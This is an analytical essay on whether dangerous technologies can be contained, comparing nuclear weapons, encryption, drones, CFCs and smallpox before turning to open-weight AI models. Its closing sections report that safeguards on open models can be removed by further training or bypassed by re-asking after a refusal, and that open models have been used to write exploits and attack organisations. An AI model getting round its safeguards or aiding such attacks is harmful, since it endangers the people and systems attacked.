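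In their 2015 paper, Wheatley and colleagues gave an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In the 2016 version, they changed this to 60 to 150 years. They admitted "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and the size of that change bears them out. They also pooled very different reactors, so a Soviet reactor of the Chernobyl type and a modern American one count equally in the denominator of the accident rate. Nearly all of the data come from designs of the 1960s and 1970s. They acknowledge this in the 2016 paper and say that newer designs have too little operating experience to analyse. This weakens any forecast for a new plant, but it weakens the forecast for the existing fleet much less, since most of the world's reactors are still of the older generation.

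Wheatley and colleagues also suggested that the worst accidents, which they call "dragon-kings", form a separate class in which one failure sets off another until nobody can stop it. Their evidence is that the four largest releases of radioactivity are outliers. But that analysis has only 15 data points, and one of the four releases, at Three Mile Island, had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

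Heavy tails affect the argument about containment in both directions. Safety programmes that learn from frequent small accidents may do nothing to reduce the rare large ones, as seems to have happened in nuclear power after 1979. But hundreds of small failures are also poor evidence that a catastrophe is near. Before the leak at Lanzhou, the average of the known escapes suggested that the next one would infect a handful of people or none.

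### Why flying became safer

Airlines are the best counter-example to the idea that a technology which spreads must cause more and more disasters. The figures come from Arnold Barnett of MIT and his co-author Jan Reig Torra, who measured the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight dies on it. Fortune (2025) gives their results for the whole world:

| Period | Passengers boarding for each death |
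|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, or by about half every decade. Barnett compared this to Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, according to MIT News. Countries with the worst records also roughly halved their risk between the last two periods.

Specialists usually credit several practices for making flying safer. Independent investigators examine every serious crash and publish the cause. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. Aircraft carry devices that warn of high ground and other aircraft, and crews practise for emergencies in simulators. Airlines also teach junior officers to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. All of these practices arrived over the same decades, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

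The record supports the high-reliability school, but aviation had advantages that other technologies lack. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even rare faults show up quickly, whereas a reactor core melts perhaps once a decade worldwide. The harm from a single crash is also limited, which let the industry learn from its disasters. The deadliest accident in aviation, the collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people.

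Flying also spread in an unusual way, because billions of people became passengers but very few became airline pilots, and two companies build most of the large jets. After Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia five months later killed 346 people, regulators were able to ground every aircraft of that type, though too late for the people on the second flight. The record is much worse for aircraft flown by many private owners and small operators. In the United States, small private and business aircraft still have about one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours flown. The airline record therefore shows that a technology can become safer while its use grows enormously, provided that trained people and a few strict authorities stay in charge of it. It is weaker evidence that a technology anybody can operate at home would become safer too.

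A falling accident rate reduces the number of accidents only if it falls faster than use grows. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, roughly 15 times as many. Because the risk per passenger fell 39-fold, annual deaths fell by more than half. If traffic had grown fiftyfold with the same improvement in safety, more people would be dying in air crashes today than in the 1970s.

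The balance was less favourable in nuclear power. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts 0.55 incidents a year in the industry's early period, 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two a year afterwards. Each reactor had become safer since the early period, but there were many more reactors, and reporting was probably more complete. Wheatley and colleagues warn that building many new reactors could again cancel out the improvement.

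How fast a technology spreads therefore matters as much as how far it spreads. Airlines halved their risk every decade, and at that pace a tenfold improvement takes about 33 years. If use of a technology grew tenfold in five years, its safety would need to improve more than six times as fast as that of airlines to keep the number of accidents constant.

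## Technologies that spread and technologies that were held back

Governments can limit how many people hold a dangerous technology only if its spread is not inevitable, and Suleyman thinks it very nearly is. Suleyman and Bhaskar list 24 general-purpose technologies (those with uses throughout the economy), from fire to the internet. They say all 24 spread around the world and the 25th is on its way. The main exception they give is nuclear weapons, which they consider only a partial one.

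The figure of 24 matches a well-known list of general-purpose technologies by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The list can show how long each technology took to spread and whether anybody managed to slow it. It isn't evidence that powerful technologies always spread, because their definition includes only technologies that eventually came into wide use.

The book cites the Ottoman Empire's resistance to printing in Arabic script as an example of failed containment. Historians disagree about whether the sultans banned it, but the first officially licensed press for Arabic script in Istanbul published its first book only in 1729, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's Bible. If a ban caused that delay, it was effective for a long time and failed only in that it eventually ended.

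Reviewers have criticised the book's history as well as its proposals. Mitcham and Fuchs wrote that professional historians of technology would find its central metaphor of waves simplistic. In that metaphor, people either ride the wave or go under, and anyone who tries to restrict a technology is fighting the tide. Mitcham and Fuchs name no historians and don't explain the objection, but an obvious version of it is that the spread of a technology, unlike a wave, depends on what governments, companies and customers decide to build, buy or forbid. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), say that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". For example, a government that thinks a technology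 is bound to spread will make little effort to stop it.

### Seven technologies compared

Somebody tried to hold back each of the seven technologies below. All are well known, and the costs and numbers of holders are approximate.

| Technology | Chokepoint | Cost | Ease of detection | Civilian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Billions of dollars | Fairly easy: large plants, and tests register on seismographs | None for bombs, large for nuclear power |
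| Biological weapons | Skill more than materials | Far less than a nuclear programme | Hard: the same equipment makes vaccines | None for weapons, large for the equipment |
| Smallpox virus | Samples at two laboratories | Little to store | Hard to find a hidden vial | Almost none outside research |
| Strong encryption | None once published | Free | Hard | Very large |
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical plants | Cheap | Easy: instruments measure them in the air | Very large until substitutes arrived |
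| Editing of human embryos for birth | Fertility clinics and embryologists | Within reach of a well-funded clinic | Hard before a birth | Small so far |
| Armed drones | Engines and satellite links at first, now very little | Millions for a large one, hundreds for a small one | Hard for small ones | Large for unarmed drones |

| Technology | Known holders | Time until spread | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
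| Nuclear weapons | Nine states, no non-state group | No wide spread in 81 years | Mostly contained |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Several states had programmes by the 1940s | Banned, without inspections |
| Smallpox virus | Two official sites | Holders fell from dozens in the 1970s | Contained, but the chokepoint is weakening |
| Strong encryption | Billions of users | About nine years from a popular free program to the end of most controls | Everywhere |
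| CFCs | Very few lawful users | Decades to spread, then 23 years to phase out | Almost out of production |
| Editing of human embryos for birth | One scientist | Six years from the tool to the first births | Three known children |
| Armed drones | Dozens of states and many armed groups | About 15 years | Common in war |

Encryption and armed drones fit Suleyman's rule. The other five fit it badly or only in part.

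### Why so few states have the bomb

The knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon spread early. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California had a few young physicists with no access to classified information try to design a bomb. Officials thought their design would probably have worked. The physicists did not have to produce the uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and years of work.

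The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them over the next 42 years, and no other state has done so in the 20 years since North Korea's first test. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent Russia the Soviet warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

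Many more states could have built nuclear weapons than did. Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Ten states have built a weapon, so roughly seven in ten of these programmes ended without one. That share somewhat overstates how much states gave up, because it includes programmes that governments only considered.

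CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits three barriers with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons: treaties that made them unlawful for most countries, American promises of protection that made allies feel less need for them, and sanctions and other penalties for governments caught trying to get them. Under the central treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Some governments also used force. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites.

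The chokepoint works only if the states that control it don't share their materials and technology. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found that outside help had been a major factor in the spread of the bomb over the long term, first from superpowers and later from states such as Pakistan and North Korea. In the best-known case, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment and designs to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The political scientist Joseph Nye points out in The Jordan Times' *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* that a terrorist group could steal material or buy it on the black market, so its technical skill is not the only thing that matters. Both CNAS and Nye doubt that the number of nuclear-armed states will stay where it is. Nye thinks the main question is whether America's allies will keep trusting its protection, which has little to do with how hard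 it is to enrich uranium.

### Two cases of failed containment

In the early 1990s American law classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people overseas could legally buy and scan.

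The government did let companies export software with short, 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in roughly a week by trying possible values on his institute's computers. By then foreign firms were selling strong products that American firms could not export, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls. Browsers and websites kept supporting the weak ciphers for years. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force many of them to fall back on the old export-grade keys, so the attempt at containment did some lasting damage.

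Controls on encryption failed almost completely, and it became widely available. Police forces complain, sometimes rightly, that they can't read criminals' messages, but no disaster followed. The same mathematics protects bank payments, and most people have benefited from the spread of encryption.

Armed drones spread despite limits on their export. The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001 and for years sold armed models to very few countries, partly because of an international agreement to limit exports of missiles and large unmanned aircraft. China, which had not joined the agreement, sold its own drones to countries the United States had refused, and Turkey built a cheap and effective model. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq dropped grenades from small drones of the kind that hobbyists buy. The restrictions on large aircraft also didn't stop people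 from building small attack drones out of motors, cameras and batteries made for civilians. Ukraine now makes millions of small attack drones a year.

### Four cases of partial or lasting success

CFCs are the strongest evidence that a technology can be withdrawn after it has spread worldwide. They were in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to replace CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and from 2010 the ban on production for ordinary uses covered developing countries too. Cheating was still possible, but monitoring stations could detect the emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern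 China, and emissions soon fell.

Nobody could detect biological weapons in that way. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans their development and possession but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The anthrax from Sverdlovsk came from that programme. The ban may still have done some good, since no government now admits to having biological weapons or argues that it should. But the United States had already renounced them in 1969. Germs are also hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and a state with nuclear weapons gains little from them, so many generals might have held back without the treaty.

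People deliberately made smallpox virus scarcer. Dozens of laboratories held it in the mid-1970s. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, all but two official sites destroyed their samples or gave them up, apart from any samples forgotten in freezers. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000 using DNA ordered by mail. Limiting samples is therefore less effective than it was, and control of smallpox virus now depends partly on the companies that sell DNA.

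The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of two embryos, now twin girls, to try to protect them from HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody has confirmed another such birth since. The tools are cheap and common, so limited access to them doesn't explain this. Laws and professional disgrace surely deter some people, but demand is also low, because parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually have doctors screen their embryos instead. In 2025 American start-ups raised money for research on editing embryos, so the restraint may be temporary.

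### What forecasters expected

For decades, politicians and experts predicted that nuclear weapons would spread much further than they have. Yusuf examined American intelligence estimates and academic studies from 1945 onwards and found them on the whole far too pessimistic, with independent experts further off than the intelligence agencies.

The most famous forecast is President Kennedy's, which people often misquote. Asked about a nuclear test ban treaty on 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963). He then spoke of "the possibility" that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had such weapons. Yusuf turns this conditional warning about the total number of nuclear states into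 a prediction of 15 to 25 new ones.

Kennedy's condition was partly met. Later in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1970 there were six nuclear powers, counting Israel. The treaties may have kept the number down, so it doesn't prove Kennedy wrong.

Kennedy had been less careful during his election campaign. In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, he reported "indications" that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Those figures were two to four times too high if he meant nations with bombs, but may have been about right if he meant nations able to make them.

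In 1960, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow argued in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (Snow) that the nuclear powers faced a choice. Either they would accept restrictions on nuclear arms, beginning with an end to tests, or the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". He called the explosions a "certainty" only if the arms race continued. Later writers usually leave out this condition and report an unconditional prediction that a nuclear bomb was certain to go off within ten years.

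The powers then took a course in between, signing a partial test ban but continuing to build weapons rapidly. China had a bomb within four years, as Snow expected, but no bomb went off in war or by accident in the next 65 years. Snow relied on the repeated-risk argument that, with enough weapons in enough hands, some will explode "through accident, or folly, or madness". That may be true over unlimited time, but a 95 per cent chance of an explosion within ten years requires a risk of about 26 per cent a year, and he gave no reason for a figure anywhere near that high.

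| Forecast | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries could make plutonium bombs within five years; 14 more lacked only staff or money | Four of the 26 have ever built one |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers within a decade, with eight candidates named | Two of the eight by 1973, and two more later |
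| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless talks succeeded | Six in 1970; seven in 1975, counting India |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Eight more states between 1975 and 1985, and as many as 32 in all by 1995 | Two of the eight built bombs; about eight nuclear states in 1995 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | Two of the ten built bombs |

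The early forecasters mostly asked which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to build nuclear weapons had yet resisted doing so. That was probably already false, because Beaton and his colleague John Maddox later estimated that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had not built one. McNamara did estimate motives, and that part of his memorandum proved more accurate than his list. He rated China's motivation high and Israel's moderate to high, and these were the two that had built bombs by 1973. However, he rated the motives of India and South Africa as low or unclear, and both eventually built bombs.

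Experts have also erred in the other direction. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. American agencies expected China to use plutonium in its first bomb, but it used uranium. North Korea, the latest country to get the bomb, was not on any of the four lists of candidates used for the table, though later analysts suspected it. The record therefore doesn't justify dividing every alarming forecast by three.

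Experts can forecast the spread of nuclear weapons to some extent, though. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Knowing a country's politics and security evidently helps in predicting whether it will build a bomb.

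Inaccurate forecasts may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. Kennedy used his forecast to argue for a treaty, and fear of a world with dozens of nuclear states won support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the warnings led to the treaties and the treaties limited the number of nuclear states, the warnings were useful even though their numbers were wrong. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the warnings.

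### Is restraint commoner than people remember?

Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held technologies back. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many still need considerable investigation. *Paths Untaken* describes some of the odder ones. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigatonne bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up work on radioactive dust weapons. American engineers dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, and treaties ended attempts to use the weather as a weapon. People in England went without mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

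AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose, for instance by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It also lists CFCs, genetic engineering of humans and various weapons as plausible cases that the group has not examined.

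AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost a thousandth of that, yet opponents have stopped even small experiments. It attributes much of the resistance to social norms, which are especially strong when regulators enforce them. Regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. Restraint can also lead to more restraint by keeping costs high. From about 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of nuclear plants companies built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost then deterred other customers.

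People often give up technologies because they work poorly or have little use. A 10-gigatonne bomb has no sensible target, and an aircraft carrying a reactor is heavy, expensive and alarming to the people below. Maas's examples include Project West Ford, an American scheme to reflect radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The military did put the needles up in 1963, but communications satellites soon made them obsolete. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to a feeling that petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. AI Impacts raises a similar doubt about its own cases. The benefits of nuclear power and faster vaccines go to society at large, so it's unclear whether any one company gave up large profits. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

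Other technologies on Maas's list were only delayed. Electric cars came back. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, but Russians got the internet anyway. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a programme to build thinking machines, which looks less like a decision to give up the technology now than it did then. One respected person was enough to break the taboo on geoengineering research, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest. After the editor of a leading climate journal did so in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

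Maas anticipates part of this reply. When a state drops a weapon, he says, people tend to assume it would never have worked, but sometimes the real reasons were fear of the risks, a treaty or public pressure. He is right that such cases exist, and they refute the claim that restraint never happens. But a list of 160 cases can't show how common restraint is until somebody separates the technologies that were tempting from those that wouldn't have worked. Delaying a technology can also be worthwhile, even if it eventually arrives. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms in Japan for about 250 years (Maas calls it a ban, though guns remained in use).

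### The missing failures

Technologies that people gave up leave few traces. Nobody sells them, museums rarely show them, and the papers describing them may still be secret. Suppose governments and scientists tried to hold back 40 technologies and succeeded with 20. Everyone can see the 20 that spread. If historians know of only five of the successes, they would count 20 failures in 25 attempts, a failure rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent.

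Experts can add to the distortion. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers share a "proliferation paradigm", a way of seeing the nuclear past and future that limits the policies they can imagine. Someone who thinks of nuclear history as the story of proliferation will remember Pakistan's bomb more easily than Sweden's decision not to build one.

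Maas's list has the opposite bias, because he looked for cases of restraint. Combining his 160 cases with Suleyman's 24 would not remove either bias, but drawing up the list before anyone knows the outcomes would. The old nuclear forecasts come close to this, though they list countries rather than technologies. Fifty per cent of McNamara's eight candidate countries built a bomb, as did 20 per cent of the CIA's ten, 15 per cent of the National Planning Association's 26 and 8 per cent of Beaton's 24. The lists overlap and the forecasters chose countries for different reasons, but at least half the countries on each list never built a bomb. Nobody has done the same for technologies, for example by taking every invention that alarmed experts in 1970 and checking what became of it.

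### What went with successful restraint

In all five cases where a technology's spread was at least partly contained, either few people could make it or few people wanted it. Only states have produced their own material for a nuclear bomb. Few factories made CFCs, and most customers stopped wanting them once substitutes arrived. Hardly anyone has a use for smallpox, edited embryos or germ weapons. By contrast, many people wanted encryption and small drones and were able to make them.

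Detection helped with nuclear weapons and CFCs, but it was not available for the ban on biological weapons. Large civilian value made restraint harder but not impossible, as CFCs show. Maas adds other features common in his wider collection: long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks all of these are weaker or absent for AI. AI Impacts notes that an unlicensed nuclear power plant would be obvious early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI system may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

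Treaties between governments played a part in most of the successes. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing Suleyman's book in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, accept his account of the containment problem but think his remedies rely too much on the nation-state. They argue that containment has to be international and that states would have to give up some sovereignty for it. The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did require governments to accept limits and outside scrutiny, but sovereign states negotiated and enforce both treaties without a world government.

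Seven famous cases can't establish a rule, especially one worked out after seeing the results. If coin tosses decided whether each of six features was present in each case, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that some rule of the form "this feature or that one" would separate the five successes from the two failures. Calling biological weapons a success is also debatable, and reclassifying them would change the pattern. The rule is more believable than one produced by coin tosses because there is a clear reason for it to be true, which is that a technology needs both makers and buyers to spread.

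A technology held back by scarce materials or low demand can still spread if either condition changes. Horsepox virus was scarce, but it is now easier to get because it can be made from mail-order DNA. If parents came to want edited embryos for reasons other than disease, plenty of clinics could learn the technique.

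## How fast AI capabilities spread and what delay is worth

The most capable AI models are still scarce. A few companies train them, on chips that few factories can make, and most of those companies keep the parameters secret. But other developers soon publish open-weight models that can do much the same things, so no particular ability stays scarce for long. The important questions for policy are how long the delay lasts and what people manage to do in the meantime.

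### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. They compared models using the group's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date when no model had scored significantly higher.

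The result depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Six or seven months is probably a fairer estimate, and may still be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests, and the leading closed laboratories don't release everything they have.

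The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and got a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. This method measures the lag only on the day an open model comes out, while Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks until the next one.

The most careful comparison of hacking ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. Its testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Opus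 4.5, which was five months older. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, which took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what they could do to a company with defenders.

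In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3. The company reported that it beat the best American models on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But an independent assessment in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

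| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Attack by GLM-5.2 on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

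These measures conflict on whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average lag was three months from 2023 to October 2025 and has been four months since. The British testers found a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025. Later in 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the general lag might grow to nine months.

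All the figures measure how long open developers took in the past to reach a level that closed models had already passed. In April 2026 two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, and the British testers warned that their results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

A free model still costs money to run. AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less, on tasks that both models solved every time. The price fell only from $15.17 to $6.12 between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. These two falls differ too much to support a single rate. Both are also based on advertised prices, and a company trying to win customers may sell below cost.

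Newspaper comparisons of AI prices often involve models of different quality. The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) reports that the same workload cost three cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the stronger model, so this hundredfold difference doesn't measure how far the price of a given capability has fallen.

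The hardware needed for a given capability also shrinks over time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. The largest open models need far more hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Most people have to pay a hosting company to use such a model, and the company can monitor what they do. Organisations with their own data centres can therefore use a new capability unsupervised some months before private individuals can.

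### Why nobody can recall a released model

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, open-weight models are hard to control because developers cannot recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users, fix weaknesses as they appear or withdraw the model, but only because users have to go through the company. Once users have the parameters on their own machines, the main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a user can undo with some further training. Often the further training isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the British hacking tasks, the testers asked again.

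*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it for their own work. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

Too many copies of openly released AI models exist to recall them. Global Times' *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months and that other developers have built over 300,000 models from them. The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state, but it took the download figure from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Downloads overstate the number of holders because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but even a few thousand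 private copies would be too many to find. Governments could detect CFCs in the air and ask dozens of laboratories for their smallpox samples, but a file on a disk emits nothing they could detect, and anyone might have a copy.

The release of a model can't be undone, but the harm it can do afterwards depends on how well defences keep up. A model that can exploit the software of 2026, for example, becomes less useful to criminals as people replace that software.

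### The chokepoints that remain

Governments and companies can still restrict the computing power needed to train the best models, the chips that supply it, and access to the trained parameters. Each control is most effective against the newest capabilities and weakens as those capabilities age.

Matching an older frontier model takes much less computing power than training a new one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model scores 126 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scores 133 and took about a sixth as much computation to train. A limit on training runs as large as GPT-4's would have delayed GPT-4, but it would not have stopped a developer from training a better model by the end of 2024.

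The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the restrictions appear to have some effect. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai pushed back its release dates after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips in other Asian countries. But chip controls can't stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. They also become less effective at limiting older capabilities, which need fewer and less advanced chips. A government would have to control gaming computers to keep people from running a model that fits on a consumer graphics card.

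Protecting a model's parameters from theft matters most before another developer publishes an equally capable model, because after that nobody needs to steal the original. Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training their own model on its answers. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Companies can make distillation harder by checking accounts more carefully and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but they still have to show customers the answers.

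The nuclear chokepoint has lasted much longer than the one for AI because bombs still need scarce uranium or plutonium, while the computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Controls on AI therefore mainly limit access to about the latest year of progress.

### Chinese developers that hold models back

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, so those companies and Beijing are another chokepoint. In August 2026 neither seemed to be restricting releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that open releases had continued and argued that the Chinese government, which wants both openness and control, had not yet decided how to balance them. That month Alibaba promised to publish the parameters of its best model, Qwen3.8-Max, within a week, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source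 new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*.

By November, some Chinese companies had begun to limit what they released. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that Alibaba had launched its next flagship without publishing the parameters. Tencent cut hacking abilities from a new model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, then published it the same month. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and perhaps restricting the overseas use of "world-leading" models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models, without doing so now.

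Reports that Chinese developers now withhold their best models are true of Alibaba's flagship but not of the whole industry. Chinese companies released 16 models in a single month that autumn, and an engineer at DeepSeek rejected American calls to slow down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep AI open and affordable. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company with a popular paid service can lose business by letting others run its model. The cuts to hacking ability may not last, because anyone with the parameters can try to train the missing skills back in.

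### What spread gives a person who intends harm

The clearest evidence comes from hacking. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update, revealing where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Writing them previously took rare skill, and anyone can download the model.

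Criminals are already using open models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. According to a Forbes report cited by NDTV Profit, another hacker used DeepSeek, Kimi and an older version of Claude to attack as many as 100 organisations. Claude is a closed model, so withholding its parameters did not stop the hacker from using it. Neither report shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

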